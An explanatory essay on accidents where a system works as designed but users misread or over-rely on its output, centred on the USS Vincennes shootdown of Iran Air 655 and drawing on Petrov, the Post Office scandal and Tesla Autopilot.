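# When a system works as designed but its users misunderstand the output

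## What does it mean for a system to work as designed and still mislead its users?

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, which joins radar, computers, displays and missiles, recorded the airliner climbing, but the crew reported it descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the official investigators found the crew had misinterpreted the system's data on altitude, speed and bearing.

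Accident investigators usually look for something that broke, such as a cracked turbine blade or a software bug, but in some accidents they find no such fault. The system does what its builders intended, and its users either misunderstand its output or draw a conclusion that a true output doesn't support.

A system works as designed when it meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do, but a specification can be narrow. Suppose one requires a radar console to show the altitude of a selected aircraft in feet, correct to within 100 feet, with a new figure every few seconds. A console that does this with a small column of digits would meet the specification, even if the operator has to remember the last figure and compare it with the new one to know whether the aircraft is climbing. A system can therefore pass what engineers call verification, which checks a product against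 its specification, but fail validation, which checks whether the product serves the people who need it.

Misunderstandings tend to arise at the interface, which here means everything that conveys a system's state to its users, including displays, sounds, labels, wording and controls. Silence also counts, because a driver whose car gives no warning will usually conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

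Users can misread a system's output or place more reliance on it than it supports. In a misreading, the user has a false belief about what the output means, as when an operator believes the altitude is falling while it is rising. In misplaced reliance, the user reads the output correctly but uses it for a conclusion it cannot support. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives a mild example. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried out Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, which steers the car but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He praised its performance in an email and admitted that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. McNeill had not misread any display. He relied on the car's smooth driving, which was good evidence that it could hold its lane on those roads but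 poor evidence that he could stop watching. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because a clearer display may correct a misreading but do nothing about misplaced reliance.

### Four combinations of output and understanding

An output can be correct or wrong, and the user can understand it or not. Understanding an output here includes knowing both what it means and how much to rely on it.

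| | User understood the output | User misunderstood the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output correct** | USS Sides, 1988: the captain of a nearby ship saw the same aircraft climbing and judged it an airliner | USS Vincennes, 1988: the system recorded a climb and the crew reported a descent |
| **Output wrong** | Stanislav Petrov, 1983: a Soviet officer doubted a false warning of a missile attack | UK Post Office: managers believed faulty accounts and prosecuted innocent people |

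Captain Carlson of the USS Sides understood Flight 655 better than the crew of the Vincennes did, despite having an inferior view of it. He noticed that the aircraft gave off none of the electronic emissions of an F-14 fighter and that his radar showed a gradual ascent, so he took it for a civilian airliner. He kept this to himself because, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he assumed that the Aegis radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture than his own. His belief about the radar was reasonable, but he made a small error of misplaced reliance when he inferred from it that the crew was reading the radar correctly.

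Petrov was on duty on 26 September 1983 when the Soviet early-warning system signalled the launch of five American intercontinental missiles. Its message changed from "Launch" to "Missile strike", the system's highest level of certainty. Petrov had about 25 minutes before a missile could land. After five minutes, he decided that the alarm was probably false and reported a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he already didn't much trust the system. Ground radar showed no missiles, but this was weak evidence because it would have shown none in the first minutes of a real attack either. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds.

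According to Kahn and colleagues, a faulty accounting system in the Post Office case led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, for embezzlement. They describe users who accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, and who preferred the unlikely theory that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. Petrov had considered whether what his screen showed was plausible before he acted on it. The people with power over the prosecutions seem either not to have considered whether the accounts were plausible or not to have acted on the answer.

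### A test for membership

An accident belongs to this category if the system met its specification and a user who understood the same output would have acted correctly.

The Vincennes case passes the first half of the test. Carlson is about the closest real counterpart to the imagined replacement, though the comparison is loose because he was on another ship with another radar. Whether Aegis passes the second half is harder to judge, because it depends on what one thinks its specification should have covered. The Post Office case also passes the first half, since a prosecutor who knew that accounting software can produce false shortfalls would have looked for other evidence. It fails the second half because the software was faulty. The test doesn't apply to Petrov's case, because he made no mistake.

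A system can produce a wrong output while working as designed. For example, an alarm's designers have to trade missed dangers against false alarms, and an alarm that sounds falsely at the rate they chose is meeting its specification. Users misunderstand the alarm if they treat every warning as certain or assume that every warning is false.

The phrase "acted rightly" also needs care, because philosophers disagree about whether people may act only on what they know or also on what they have good reason to believe. Someone who follows a reliable instrument on the one day it is wrong acts reasonably but still does harm. The test excludes this case because a better understanding of the instrument would not have made a difference.

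The test is hardest to apply when an output is true but badly presented. Almost anyone can learn to read almost any display with enough training and time, so an ideal user would nearly always pass and we would learn very little. The test is informative only if the imagined replacement has the ordinary training for the job and the time and workload of the actual event. The explanation lies largely with the individual if most such people would have read the output correctly, and largely with the interface if many would have got it wrong. Both kinds of accident belong to the category, but a navy or a manufacturer should respond to them differently. This problem is central to the Vincennes case. The captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, the label operators use for an object on radar. The reply "descending" was true of the aircraft that then carried the number, but the system had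 moved the number to a different aircraft from the one he meant.

A second difficulty is that people disagree about what a specification should cover. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts, and the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. This can be called a system failure, but one can also argue that Tesla had built the system to assist an attentive driver, who would have braked. Kahn and colleagues report that the US road-safety regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a part, and judged that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. If misuse is foreseeable, a specification that ignores it seems incomplete, and having met that specification is a weaker defence.

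The test assumes that a user who understands an output will keep acting on that understanding for hours, and McNeill's email shows that this does not always hold. He added that what he had done was not a recommended use, so he knew the system's limits and still let his attention lapse. In tasks that consist mostly of waiting, the imagined replacement may do no better than the original user.

### Older names for the problem

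Researchers on automation had a vocabulary for these errors well before the current interest in AI. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, one at the Catholic University of America and the other at the engineering firm Honeywell, divided the ways people deal with automation into four:

- *Use* is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by its operators.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or to make biased decisions.
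- *Disuse* is neglect of automation that could have helped.
- *Abuse* is the automation of a task by designers, and its introduction by managers, without due regard for the effect on human performance. It leaves the operator with whatever jobs the machine happens not to do.

"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" traces much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who ignored the base rate, meaning how common the dangerous condition is. If a fault is present in one check out of ten thousand, and the alarm catches it but also sounds wrongly in one check out of a hundred, then roughly 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Operators who learn to ignore such an alarm are responding sensibly to their experience, but they will also ignore it when the fault is real.

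*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) defines misuse as relying too heavily on automation and disuse as under-using it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates these two main errors. After the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

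These terms measure how much people rely on a machine, so they describe misreadings poorly. An operator who believes that a climbing aircraft is descending may be relying on the display exactly as much as they should, but is wrong about what it shows. Kahn and colleagues classify the Vincennes, their Aegis case, as bias *against* automation, the reverse of automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or its silence, over other available evidence. Their label fits a crew that saw the right altitude and overruled it, but it fits much less well if the crew never took in the right altitude, or got a true answer about the wrong aircraft. One could just as easily accuse the crew of over-reliance, since they trusted a track number to stay with its aircraft.

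The idea of abuse applies better here because it places part of the cause with designers and managers. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. *Misplaced reliance*, as used here, overlaps heavily with their *misuse*. *Misreading* has no counterpart among their four terms.

Philosophers have also asked whether users could have caught the error. In 1998, Jeroen van den Hoven described users as epistemically dependent on a system when they can explain what they did and why only in the system's terms. For accidents, a looser definition is more useful: users are epistemically dependent to the extent that the output is difficult for them to check independently. For example, recruiters who receive a computer's score for a video interview could watch the recording, but many don't have time and so depend on the score.

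Opacity is a different problem from dependence, although the two often occur together. Anyone can understand a program that flips a coin to choose between two answers, but a user with no other source of information cannot tell whether today's answer is right. Knowing what an output measures and how often it is wrong does not reveal *which* outputs are wrong. For that, users need what philosophers call a defeater, which is information that counts against the conclusion. An undercutting defeater gives reason to think the system is unreliable in the case at hand, and a rebutting defeater gives independent reason to think the output is false. Petrov had something of both, because he distrusted the system and had his own belief about how a nuclear war would start. The crew of the Vincennes were less dependent than the recruiters, because correct information about the airliner was available on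 their own ship. They failed to pick it up, so their case needs a different explanation from one in which no check was possible.

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig drew another distinction. He expected complex and opaque military technologies to produce sabotage, accidents and emergent effects, which are the unplanned results of many interacting parts. Only sabotage requires an enemy. For Danzig this is the distinction that matters, because deterrence can discourage malevolence but not inadvertence, and he wanted the American military to shift some of its planning effort from the first to the second. A misread display is plainly a case of inadvertence. It could count as an accident, or as an emergent effect if one thinks of operator and machine as interacting parts that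 each behave normally but together produce a disaster. Danzig told Breaking Defense for *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) that the people who make such errors are "frequently quite smart", but that the technologies are so opaque that there are limits to how well people can understand them.

People sometimes say that such a system "failed as designed", a phrase with at least three meanings. A fuse fails as designed when it melts to protect a circuit. The second meaning is what writers on AI safety call a failure of specification, in which a system pursues something subtly different from what its designer intended. In the third, which is the one that matters here, the system meets its specification, and the harm comes from a user's false belief about an output or from reliance that the output does not justify. *Towards a Theory for Unintended Consequences in Engineering Design*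 (Walsh, Dong and Tumer, 2019) uses a wider term, defining unintended consequences as behaviours that nobody deliberately designed into a system and that occur even while it operates normally. That definition includes effects on society and the environment that involve no misunderstanding by users.

*Unintended Consequences*, a critique of the phrase, argues that it lets people treat predictable problems as outside the designer's responsibility. "Worked as designed" invites the same misuse, because whoever wrote the specification also decided what would count as a fault. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the causes of military accidents in how armed forces acquire systems and develop software, well before operators use them.

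## Why was a climbing airliner reported as descending?

Data tapes from the Vincennes preserve the airliner's altitude, range and speed, along with most of the buttons that console operators pressed. However, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, points out that nobody taped the internal voice circuit on which operators reported a descent. Any explanation therefore has to rely on both exact machine data and what people remembered days later.

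Most of the evidence comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and two superiors added comments: General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. During the critical minutes, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Its crew had already labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter because an operator had linked it to a stray military identification code, probably from another aircraft. The table compares the altitudes recorded on the tapes with those crew members later recalled.

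| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitudes recalled by crew members (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| about 40 | 4,000 | 9,800 |
| about 30 | 7,000 | 8,000 to 9,000 |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 9,000 and 10,500 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700, 7,800 and 11,000 |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | 6,000 to 10,000 |

The recalled figures in the table are all too high for distances of more than 20 miles, and all but one are too low from 15 miles inward. Read in order, they therefore show a descent, although the aircraft was climbing.

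At least four crew members remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet around the time of the engagement, and the ship's written report that day gave the same altitude. The airliner passed 7,800 feet twice, once while climbing about 27 miles out and once while falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. Fogarty concluded that one operator's memory of 7,800 feet at six miles came from the fall. So part of the descent the crew remembered was probably real, but they later placed it before the launch. This can't fully explain the reported descent, because the captain and his air-warfare officer both testified that they heard reports of a descent before the order to fire.

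### An attack that the crew expected

Fogarty saw such large differences between the tapes and the testimony that he asked the Navy for medical experts. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people perceive evidence as fitting the situation they already believe they are in.

The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airfield from which the airliner took off. The stray identification code then seemed to confirm that the aircraft was an F-14. The crew could expect an attacker to descend and accelerate towards its target, and on this theory people under stress reject figures that don't fit their expectations.

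Crist thought this was the most reasonable explanation for the behaviour of the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was the main source of the descent reports. The character read-out at his console, which gave a selected aircraft's altitude, speed and range as numbers, would have shown a steady climb. He testified that he had used every free moment on the voice circuit to keep his commanders from forgetting the aircraft, and he was reportedly yelling towards the end. The medical experts also thought that he saw the officer in the anti-air post as inexperienced and weak, and had taken on a leading role.

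The timing fits the theory poorly. The coordinator said he had the altitude right, at 11,000 feet, when the aircraft was 15 miles away, and the crew had already been calling it an F-14 for about three minutes. If his belief distorted what he saw, it did so only very late, or only under the pressure of the last half-minute. The theory would have fitted an error about speed or course just as well, so it is better at explaining why a false figure might persist than where the figure came from. Some of the crew's errors also did not make the aircraft seem more like a fighter. Several operators, for example, remembered its civil identification code as 6675 when it was 6760.

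Three other members of the watch supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached it independently. If each operator had, for example, a one in twenty chance of mistaking a climb for a descent, four operators judging independently would all make that mistake only about once in 160,000 times, so their agreement would suggest that they had seen a real descent somewhere. If three of them were repeating the fourth, all four would be wrong one time in twenty.

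The testimony gives some support to the idea that operators repeated a mistaken report. One radar operator, whose console had no altitude read-out, had heard about the reported drop in altitude. But two others recalled the altitude falling when the aircraft was still 20 miles away or more, which was before the reports went wrong, according to the investigation. Unless they misremembered the time as well as the altitude, they can't have been repeating a mistaken report, because nobody had made one yet.

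### Track number 4474

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the Vincennes, offered another explanation, and Dotterway reconstructed it from interviews with him. The story of a true answer about the wrong aircraft, told earlier in connection with the captain's question, is his version of events. It runs as follows:

1. The Vincennes gave the airliner the track number 4474. USS Sides, which shared radar tracks with it over a data link, called the same aircraft 4131.
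2. Aegis recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. No alert told the operators about the change.
3. USS Spruance, in the Gulf of Oman, gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending and speeding up. A British ship, HMS Manchester, then joined the link and brought the A-6's track with it.
4. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and read off the A-6's data: descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

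The tapes confirm part of this account. Manchester transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the south-east. An operator on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds, when the airliner was between 25 and 22 miles away. The console would have shown 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The tapes show the airliner at no more than 385 knots before the missiles hit it, yet two operators remembered 445 and 450 knots, and the ship's report that day gave 445. The A-6 and the falling wreck are both obvious sources for the higher speed, and the US Department of Defense's timeline lists no speeds for the fall that would help to choose between them.

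Fogarty rejected the idea of a mix-up between tracks because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 during the period. But Rogers's account depends on two aircraft having carried 4474, and the investigation's own timeline shows that two did.

The statistical case is weaker than it looks because it doesn't show whether the crew's reports came from the 4474 reading. Dotterway plotted the tape readings and found a correlation between range and altitude of −0.293 with that reading included and −0.997 without it. The difference strongly suggests that the reading belonged to a different aircraft, but the timeline had already placed it in the Gulf of Oman.

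The account has other gaps. The tapes contain only one altitude for the A-6, which cannot show a descent, so the claim that it was descending rests on Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the matter. The information coordinator remembered that the airliner's number had changed to 4131 when it was more than 30 miles away, so he at least should not have been misled. 4474 disappeared from the ship's system about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, before the airliner came within 15 miles, so nobody could have been reading the A-6's altitude when the coordinator's own reports went wrong. It is probably impossible to find out whether anyone typed 4474 at the command table, because technicians could not extract the actions at the consoles used by the captain and his two senior watch officers.

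Dotterway concluded that the failure to tell two aircraft apart mattered more than stress. Rogers was more cautious, and described the track number as one part of a larger explanation.

### Figures without a direction

Fogarty's simpler suggestion was that, in the excitement, the coordinator may have passed on only the range, which his listeners mistook for altitude, or may have confused the two figures on his own read-out.

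The coordinator's testimony closely fits the idea that he mistook range for altitude. He remembered no change in altitude between 15 miles and 11 miles, and then a decline. From that point the range runs 11, 10, 9. Read as thousands of feet, those figures give a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate that Crist gives for the coordinator's reports. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but its altitude on the tapes was then 12,950 feet.

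The first version, in which the listeners made the mistake, seems unlikely because the coordinator testified that he himself had reported a declining altitude. The second is still possible, but its only support is that it fits one man's memory well. It can't explain the speed of 445 knots or why operators remembered a decline beginning 20 miles out or earlier.

A confusion of this kind is easier when the display doesn't show which way a figure is moving. The read-out gave altitude as a number with no indication of climb or descent, and the large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude at all. Consider two successive readings from the tapes. At 25 miles the airliner was at 8,400 feet, and about half a minute later, at 22 miles, it was at 9,200 feet. An operator who remembered the first figure could work out the climb:

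9,200 − 8,400 = +800 feet, or about 1,600 feet a minute upwards.

One operator who was tracking the aircraft remembered its altitude at 25 miles as 12,000 feet. With that figure in mind, the same correct reading gives:

9,200 − 12,000 = −2,800 feet, or about 5,600 feet a minute downwards.

In both cases, the display is accurate and the operator reads it correctly. Misremembering one altitude is enough to make the aircraft appear to be descending steeply, and every later reading below 12,000 feet would seem to confirm the descent. The airliner stayed below that altitude until it was 14 miles away.

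The remembered figure of 12,000 feet may also be connected to the track number. The A-6 was at 11,900 feet, and the operator on the Vincennes selected its track when the airliner was about 25 miles away. The operator who remembered 12,000 feet said that the decrease began between 25 and 20 miles. If somebody read the A-6's altitude aloud as the airliner's, later and correct readings of the airliner would have looked like a descent, even if the tapes show no descending A-6. This remains a conjecture, because no witness described it happening.

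The missing indicator cannot fully explain the error, because the crew had worked with the same displays since the ship arrived in the Gulf. Faulty memory doesn't explain the coordinator's reports either. He remembered 11,000 feet correctly, and any correct reading after that would have been higher, so he must have had the wrong current altitude when he reported a descent.

### How the report reached the captain

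Rogers did not normally use his own read-out. He relied on an experienced air-warfare officer, whom he had moved to a seat beside him for operations in the Gulf. This officer had a read-out directly in front of him. According to the US Department of Defense, he told the inquiry that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable rather than to data. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said.

Crist sharply criticised the officer for accepting the word of one or two petty officers when a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. He thought the officer had done so because it matched what he already believed. Crist also criticised the new seating, which left a less experienced officer in the ship's anti-air post and in practice removed a check on the operators' reports. That less experienced officer also had trouble with the launch procedure. A colleague at the missile console pressed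 a button more than twenty times to request a radar for guiding the missiles, but could not get one because the officer had not completed the authorisation.

Crowe was more forgiving, arguing that a crew in combat cannot check every piece of information twice and that officers have to rely on their teams. He still thought one of the two officers should have confirmed the report that the aircraft was descending, particularly when it changed their understanding of the situation just as the captain was deciding whether to fire.

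Relaying explains how a mistake made by one or two people spread to the command table, but not why they made it. The captain formed his false belief about the aircraft from a colleague's spoken report, not by misreading an altitude display, since he did not look at one.

### Other people who watched the same aircraft

Captain Carlson's crew on USS Sides tracked the airliner correctly. Members of his watch remembered it climbing through 5,000 feet and then 7,000 feet, and Carlson noted 11,000 feet. He considered the missing radar emissions, how far from his ship the aircraft would pass, and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

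Sides and the Vincennes tracked the same aircraft, but their circumstances differed too much for the comparison to serve as a controlled experiment. Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was not flying towards it. The airliner's surviving track number, 4131, was also the one that Sides had given it, so an operator there who asked about the familiar number would have got the right aircraft. The comparison therefore fits the stress theory and the track-number theory equally well. It does count against any suggestion that the aircraft behaved misleadingly. It also shows that hearing the word "F-14" was not enough to cause the error, since an officer on Sides remembered hearing the Vincennes announce an F-14 over the radio.

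Correct information was also lost on Sides. Two operators thought the aircraft was a regular commercial flight and believed they had told the officer in charge of the watch, but he did not recall hearing it.

A better comparison may come from the Vincennes. After the crew had labelled the contact an F-14, one officer in the same room saw it rising slowly at around 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told the captain and the air-warfare officer that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. This officer was in the same fight and had heard the same talk of fighters, so the conditions on board evidently did not make a misreading inevitable, at least at that point, two minutes before the launch.

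### Did the altitude error decide the outcome?

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about the importance of the last report of a rapid descent towards the ship. Crist wrote that it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information would have settled the matter either way.

Crist and Crowe differed partly over how long Captain Rogers had been hearing that the aircraft was descending. Crist described the air-warfare officer telling Rogers this as fact during the final minute and forty seconds. Crowe estimated that the first such report came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Fogarty's findings are closer to Crowe's, since he judged that the altitudes passed to Rogers were correct until about 20 seconds before Rogers turned the firing key.

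The interval may have been even shorter. The coordinator testified that he reported a declining altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at nine. On the tapes, the airliner was 12 miles away five seconds before Rogers turned the key, and 10 miles away when the first missile launched, 17 seconds after he turned it. If the coordinator's ranges are right, he made all of his descent reports after the decision. Crowe placed the first report earlier, between 15 and 12 miles, and remembered ranges are no more reliable than remembered altitudes. Still, the evidence that anyone reported a descent in time to affect the captain's decision is weaker than most retellings imply.

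They also differed over what a climb would have proved. Crowe pointed out that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet was still low enough to attack the ship. He also listed problems unrelated to altitude, including the aircraft's failure to answer warnings and its course straight towards the Vincennes. Rogers had sought and received permission to fire at 20 miles, when the altitudes he was hearing were correct.

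However, Rogers did not fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it, so he was apparently still open to evidence. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft has no hostile intent. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis system's data.

How much the false report mattered depends on whether we compare it with no report or with a true one. With no report, Rogers would still have faced a silent aircraft closing at about six miles a minute and believed that his missiles would become less effective inside 10 miles, so he probably would have fired. A true report would have told him that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet inside a commercial air corridor, which was positive evidence against an attack. He might have waited a few more seconds, or it might have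 made no difference, since he had already heard one officer suggest that the aircraft was an airliner. The altitude error made firing easier to justify, but nobody has shown that it changed the decision.

### The Vincennes as a model

The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. A wrong figure entered the crew's conversation, perhaps from the A-6 or from confusion with range. The crew's expectations made it believable, the displays made the error hard to notice, and the officers passed the figure on without checking it. The evidence for how the figure entered the conversation is weak.

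This uncertainty matters because each explanation points to a different repair. Fogarty emphasised stress and recommended research on it, including the possibility of a psychological profile for people who work in such control rooms. A track-number error calls for an alert when a number changes. Crowe wanted the Navy to examine adding an "ascending" or "descending" indicator to the large screen, which would help an operator who misremembers an earlier altitude but not one who has selected the wrong aircraft. Dotterway worried that a poor diagnosis would lead the Navy to spend its resources on an apparent problem instead of the real one. *Machine Failing* proposes involving operators before developers settle the software's design.

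The case is good evidence that a ship's captain can believe an airliner is descending while the ship's consoles show its altitude correctly. It is much weaker evidence that people under stress see what they expect to see, though writers often cite it for that. It is also a poor example of one person misreading one machine, because most of those who believed the airliner was descending got that belief from a colleague. The case also doesn't show how much harm a misread display does on its own, because 290 people might have died even if everyone in the room had known that the airliner was climbing.

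## Is it fair to say that Aegis performed as designed?

Before the investigation came out, the press treated its outcome as a choice between blaming the crew and blaming the machine. Senior Navy officers had worried for weeks that Aegis, already a controversial system, would be blamed. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, leaked findings instead faulted the sailors who operated it. Admiral Crowe then seemed to settle the matter in his endorsement, writing that Aegis "performed as designed" and that analysis had shown its sensor data were accurate.

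In the same passage, though, Crowe asked the Navy to rework part of the system. He and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, had watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown on a mock-up of Aegis. Crowe wrote that, to their inexperienced eyes, the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from everything else. He wanted the vital data on the large screen so that the captain and his main assistants would not have to look back and forth between displays. He also recommended an indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and more "human engineering", which means fitting equipment to the people who use it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported Carlucci's announcement that the Navy would modify the displays.

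Crowe's praise and his recommendations can both be right, because Aegis may well have passed verification but failed validation. The praise is about what the radar measured and the computers recorded. The evidence for it is strong, because data from USS Sides agree with the tapes from the Vincennes. That agreement matters because the head of an Aegis programme office led the technical team that analysed the tapes. Crowe's recommendations are about whether a captain in a gun battle could get the information the computers held.

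Crowe himself did not separate the two questions. He listed the displays among the system's major advantages shortly before asking the Navy to improve them. He also did not say what the specification required, so his statement is better supported as a claim about accuracy than as a claim that Aegis met it.

### What Aegis could identify

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian, though some retellings go further than Crowe and say that it did. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

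Aegis had the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude, and its reply to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The airliner replied in Mode III. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, describes Mode III as a signal that identifies a flight as civilian, and descriptions like this probably encourage the mistaken retelling. Military aircraft can also reply in Mode III, so Fogarty called it the least reliable of the codes. The climb and the code were evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, but a person still had to draw that conclusion.

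The crew first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", a label based more on policy than on anything on a screen. In his endorsement, published by the US Department of Defense, General Crist promised to correct regional guidance under which "all" tracks originating in Iran counted as "unknown assumed enemy". Under that guidance, an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas was presumed to be an enemy before any operator had read its altitude.

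The misidentification of the airliner as an F-14 is another case of equipment that worked while its user drew the wrong conclusion. The identification supervisor had a separate indicator that picked up IFF replies from a chosen distance, the range gate. He selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have replied in Mode II, a military mode, and the supervisor would have seen that reply while he had the airliner selected.

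Nobody has established which aircraft replied, but this explanation is better supported than any explanation of the altitude error, because the tapes show how the supervisor had set the indicator. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe did not consider the error critical, because an attacker might send a civilian code or none at all.

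### Why the display had no climb indicator

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces the accident to the development of Aegis, well before 1988. He argues that the Navy and its contractor kept operators out of the design until it was too late to change much. This method is called the waterfall model because work flows in one direction. The customer sets the requirements, engineers design and build the system, and operators try it near the end. If they find the display confusing, correcting it means reopening decisions that years of other work depend on.

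Ding expects that, as a result, developers will produce awkward interfaces, miss hazards that an experienced user would have foreseen, and be unable to afford fixes for the problems that late testing reveals.

Ding's main source is Matt Jaffe, who was a systems engineer in the mid-1970s at RCA, which had won the main Aegis contract in 1969. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and he told Ding that he ended up "literally screaming" at his boss about it. He recalled that RCA would send the Navy a requirements document, and the Navy would then meet with RCA once, for a few hours.

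Jaffe conceded that his managers had some good objections. The display had little room, and more figures might overwhelm the operators. The radar's beam was also so tall that its altitude readings were imprecise, which makes a rate of change unreliable. If each reading can be wrong by 300 feet in either direction, and the computer compares readings ten seconds apart, an aircraft in level flight could appear to be climbing or diving at 3,600 feet a minute. Averaging over a longer period would steady the figure but delay it. An averaged figure would probably have worked for Flight 655, since its recorded altitude rose continuously.

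Jaffe's supervisor finally answered that the Navy had never requested such an indicator. If he was right, Crowe's sentence is accurate but also rather damning, because the Navy had ordered an Aegis console without the indicator. Jaffe blamed this on the senior project officers the Navy consulted, who had no experience operating such systems.

This is good evidence that at least one person foresaw the problem, but weaker evidence that the waterfall model caused it. Jaffe was recalling the argument in 2023, nearly half a century later, after events had apparently proved him right. A process that consulted operators every month might also have rejected the indicator for lack of space. As the altitude evidence showed, a missing indicator can't by itself explain the coordinator's false reports.

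Ding's second line of evidence is less likely to be affected by hindsight. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, criticised the testing of Aegis in a report published three weeks after the shootdown. But it had finished its interviews in March 1988, before the accident. Some tests took place on land in New Jersey, without real missile firings and on a version of Aegis that differed from the one in service. Crews could also work out roughly what kind of threat to expect, where it would come from, and when. Test threats came from a predictable area, and crews knew an attack was about to begin when aircraft left the range.

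Such tests can show that a crew can find and engage an attacker. They give little practice in deciding that an approaching aircraft is harmless, which was the task on 3 July. Fogarty suggested that live missile exercises include target drones flying like airliners, with the appropriate codes, close to simulated enemies.

### Two rival theories

Ding contrasts his account with the two theories that scholars of military accidents use most often. Normal accidents theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next with little room to intervene. High reliability theory holds that some organisations run dangerous technology safely for long periods because they train hard, learn from failures and defer to whoever has the expertise.

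| Theory | Where it places the cause | Support in the Vincennes case | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Decisions made years earlier with little advice from operators | Jaffe's rejected proposal and the GAO's criticism of testing | Records from the 1970s showing that operators wanted the indicator |
| Normal accidents | Unexpected interactions within a complex system | The track number that passed to another aircraft | Proof that the other aircraft's altitude started the false reports |
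| High reliability | The training and leadership of the organisation using the system | An inexperienced anti-air officer and commanders who did not check | Better results from other crews at the same consoles |

The reassigned track number resembles a normal accident, since it took several ships and a coincidence to produce it, but Ding replies that specialists already knew about this type of risk and that an alert could have warned the operators. That is a fair answer if the developers also knew about the risk. He offers less against high reliability theory, arguing that even an excellent crew could have struggled with the display, which is plausible but untested.

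The evidence about this crew is mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the sailors had completed a year of training on Aegis, including simulated combat. But Newsweek's investigation "Sea of Lies" (1992) described a tactical officer who was uncomfortable with computers and stuck paper notes on his screen.

Other Aegis crews used the same displays without shooting down an airliner, which is also some evidence in the system's favor. But that record reflects only errors that ended in disaster. An operator who misread an altitude on a quiet day would have corrected himself, and probably nobody would have written it down. Crowe described the Vincennes engagement as one of the Navy's first experiences with Aegis in battle, so other crews had few chances to make the same mistake in combat.

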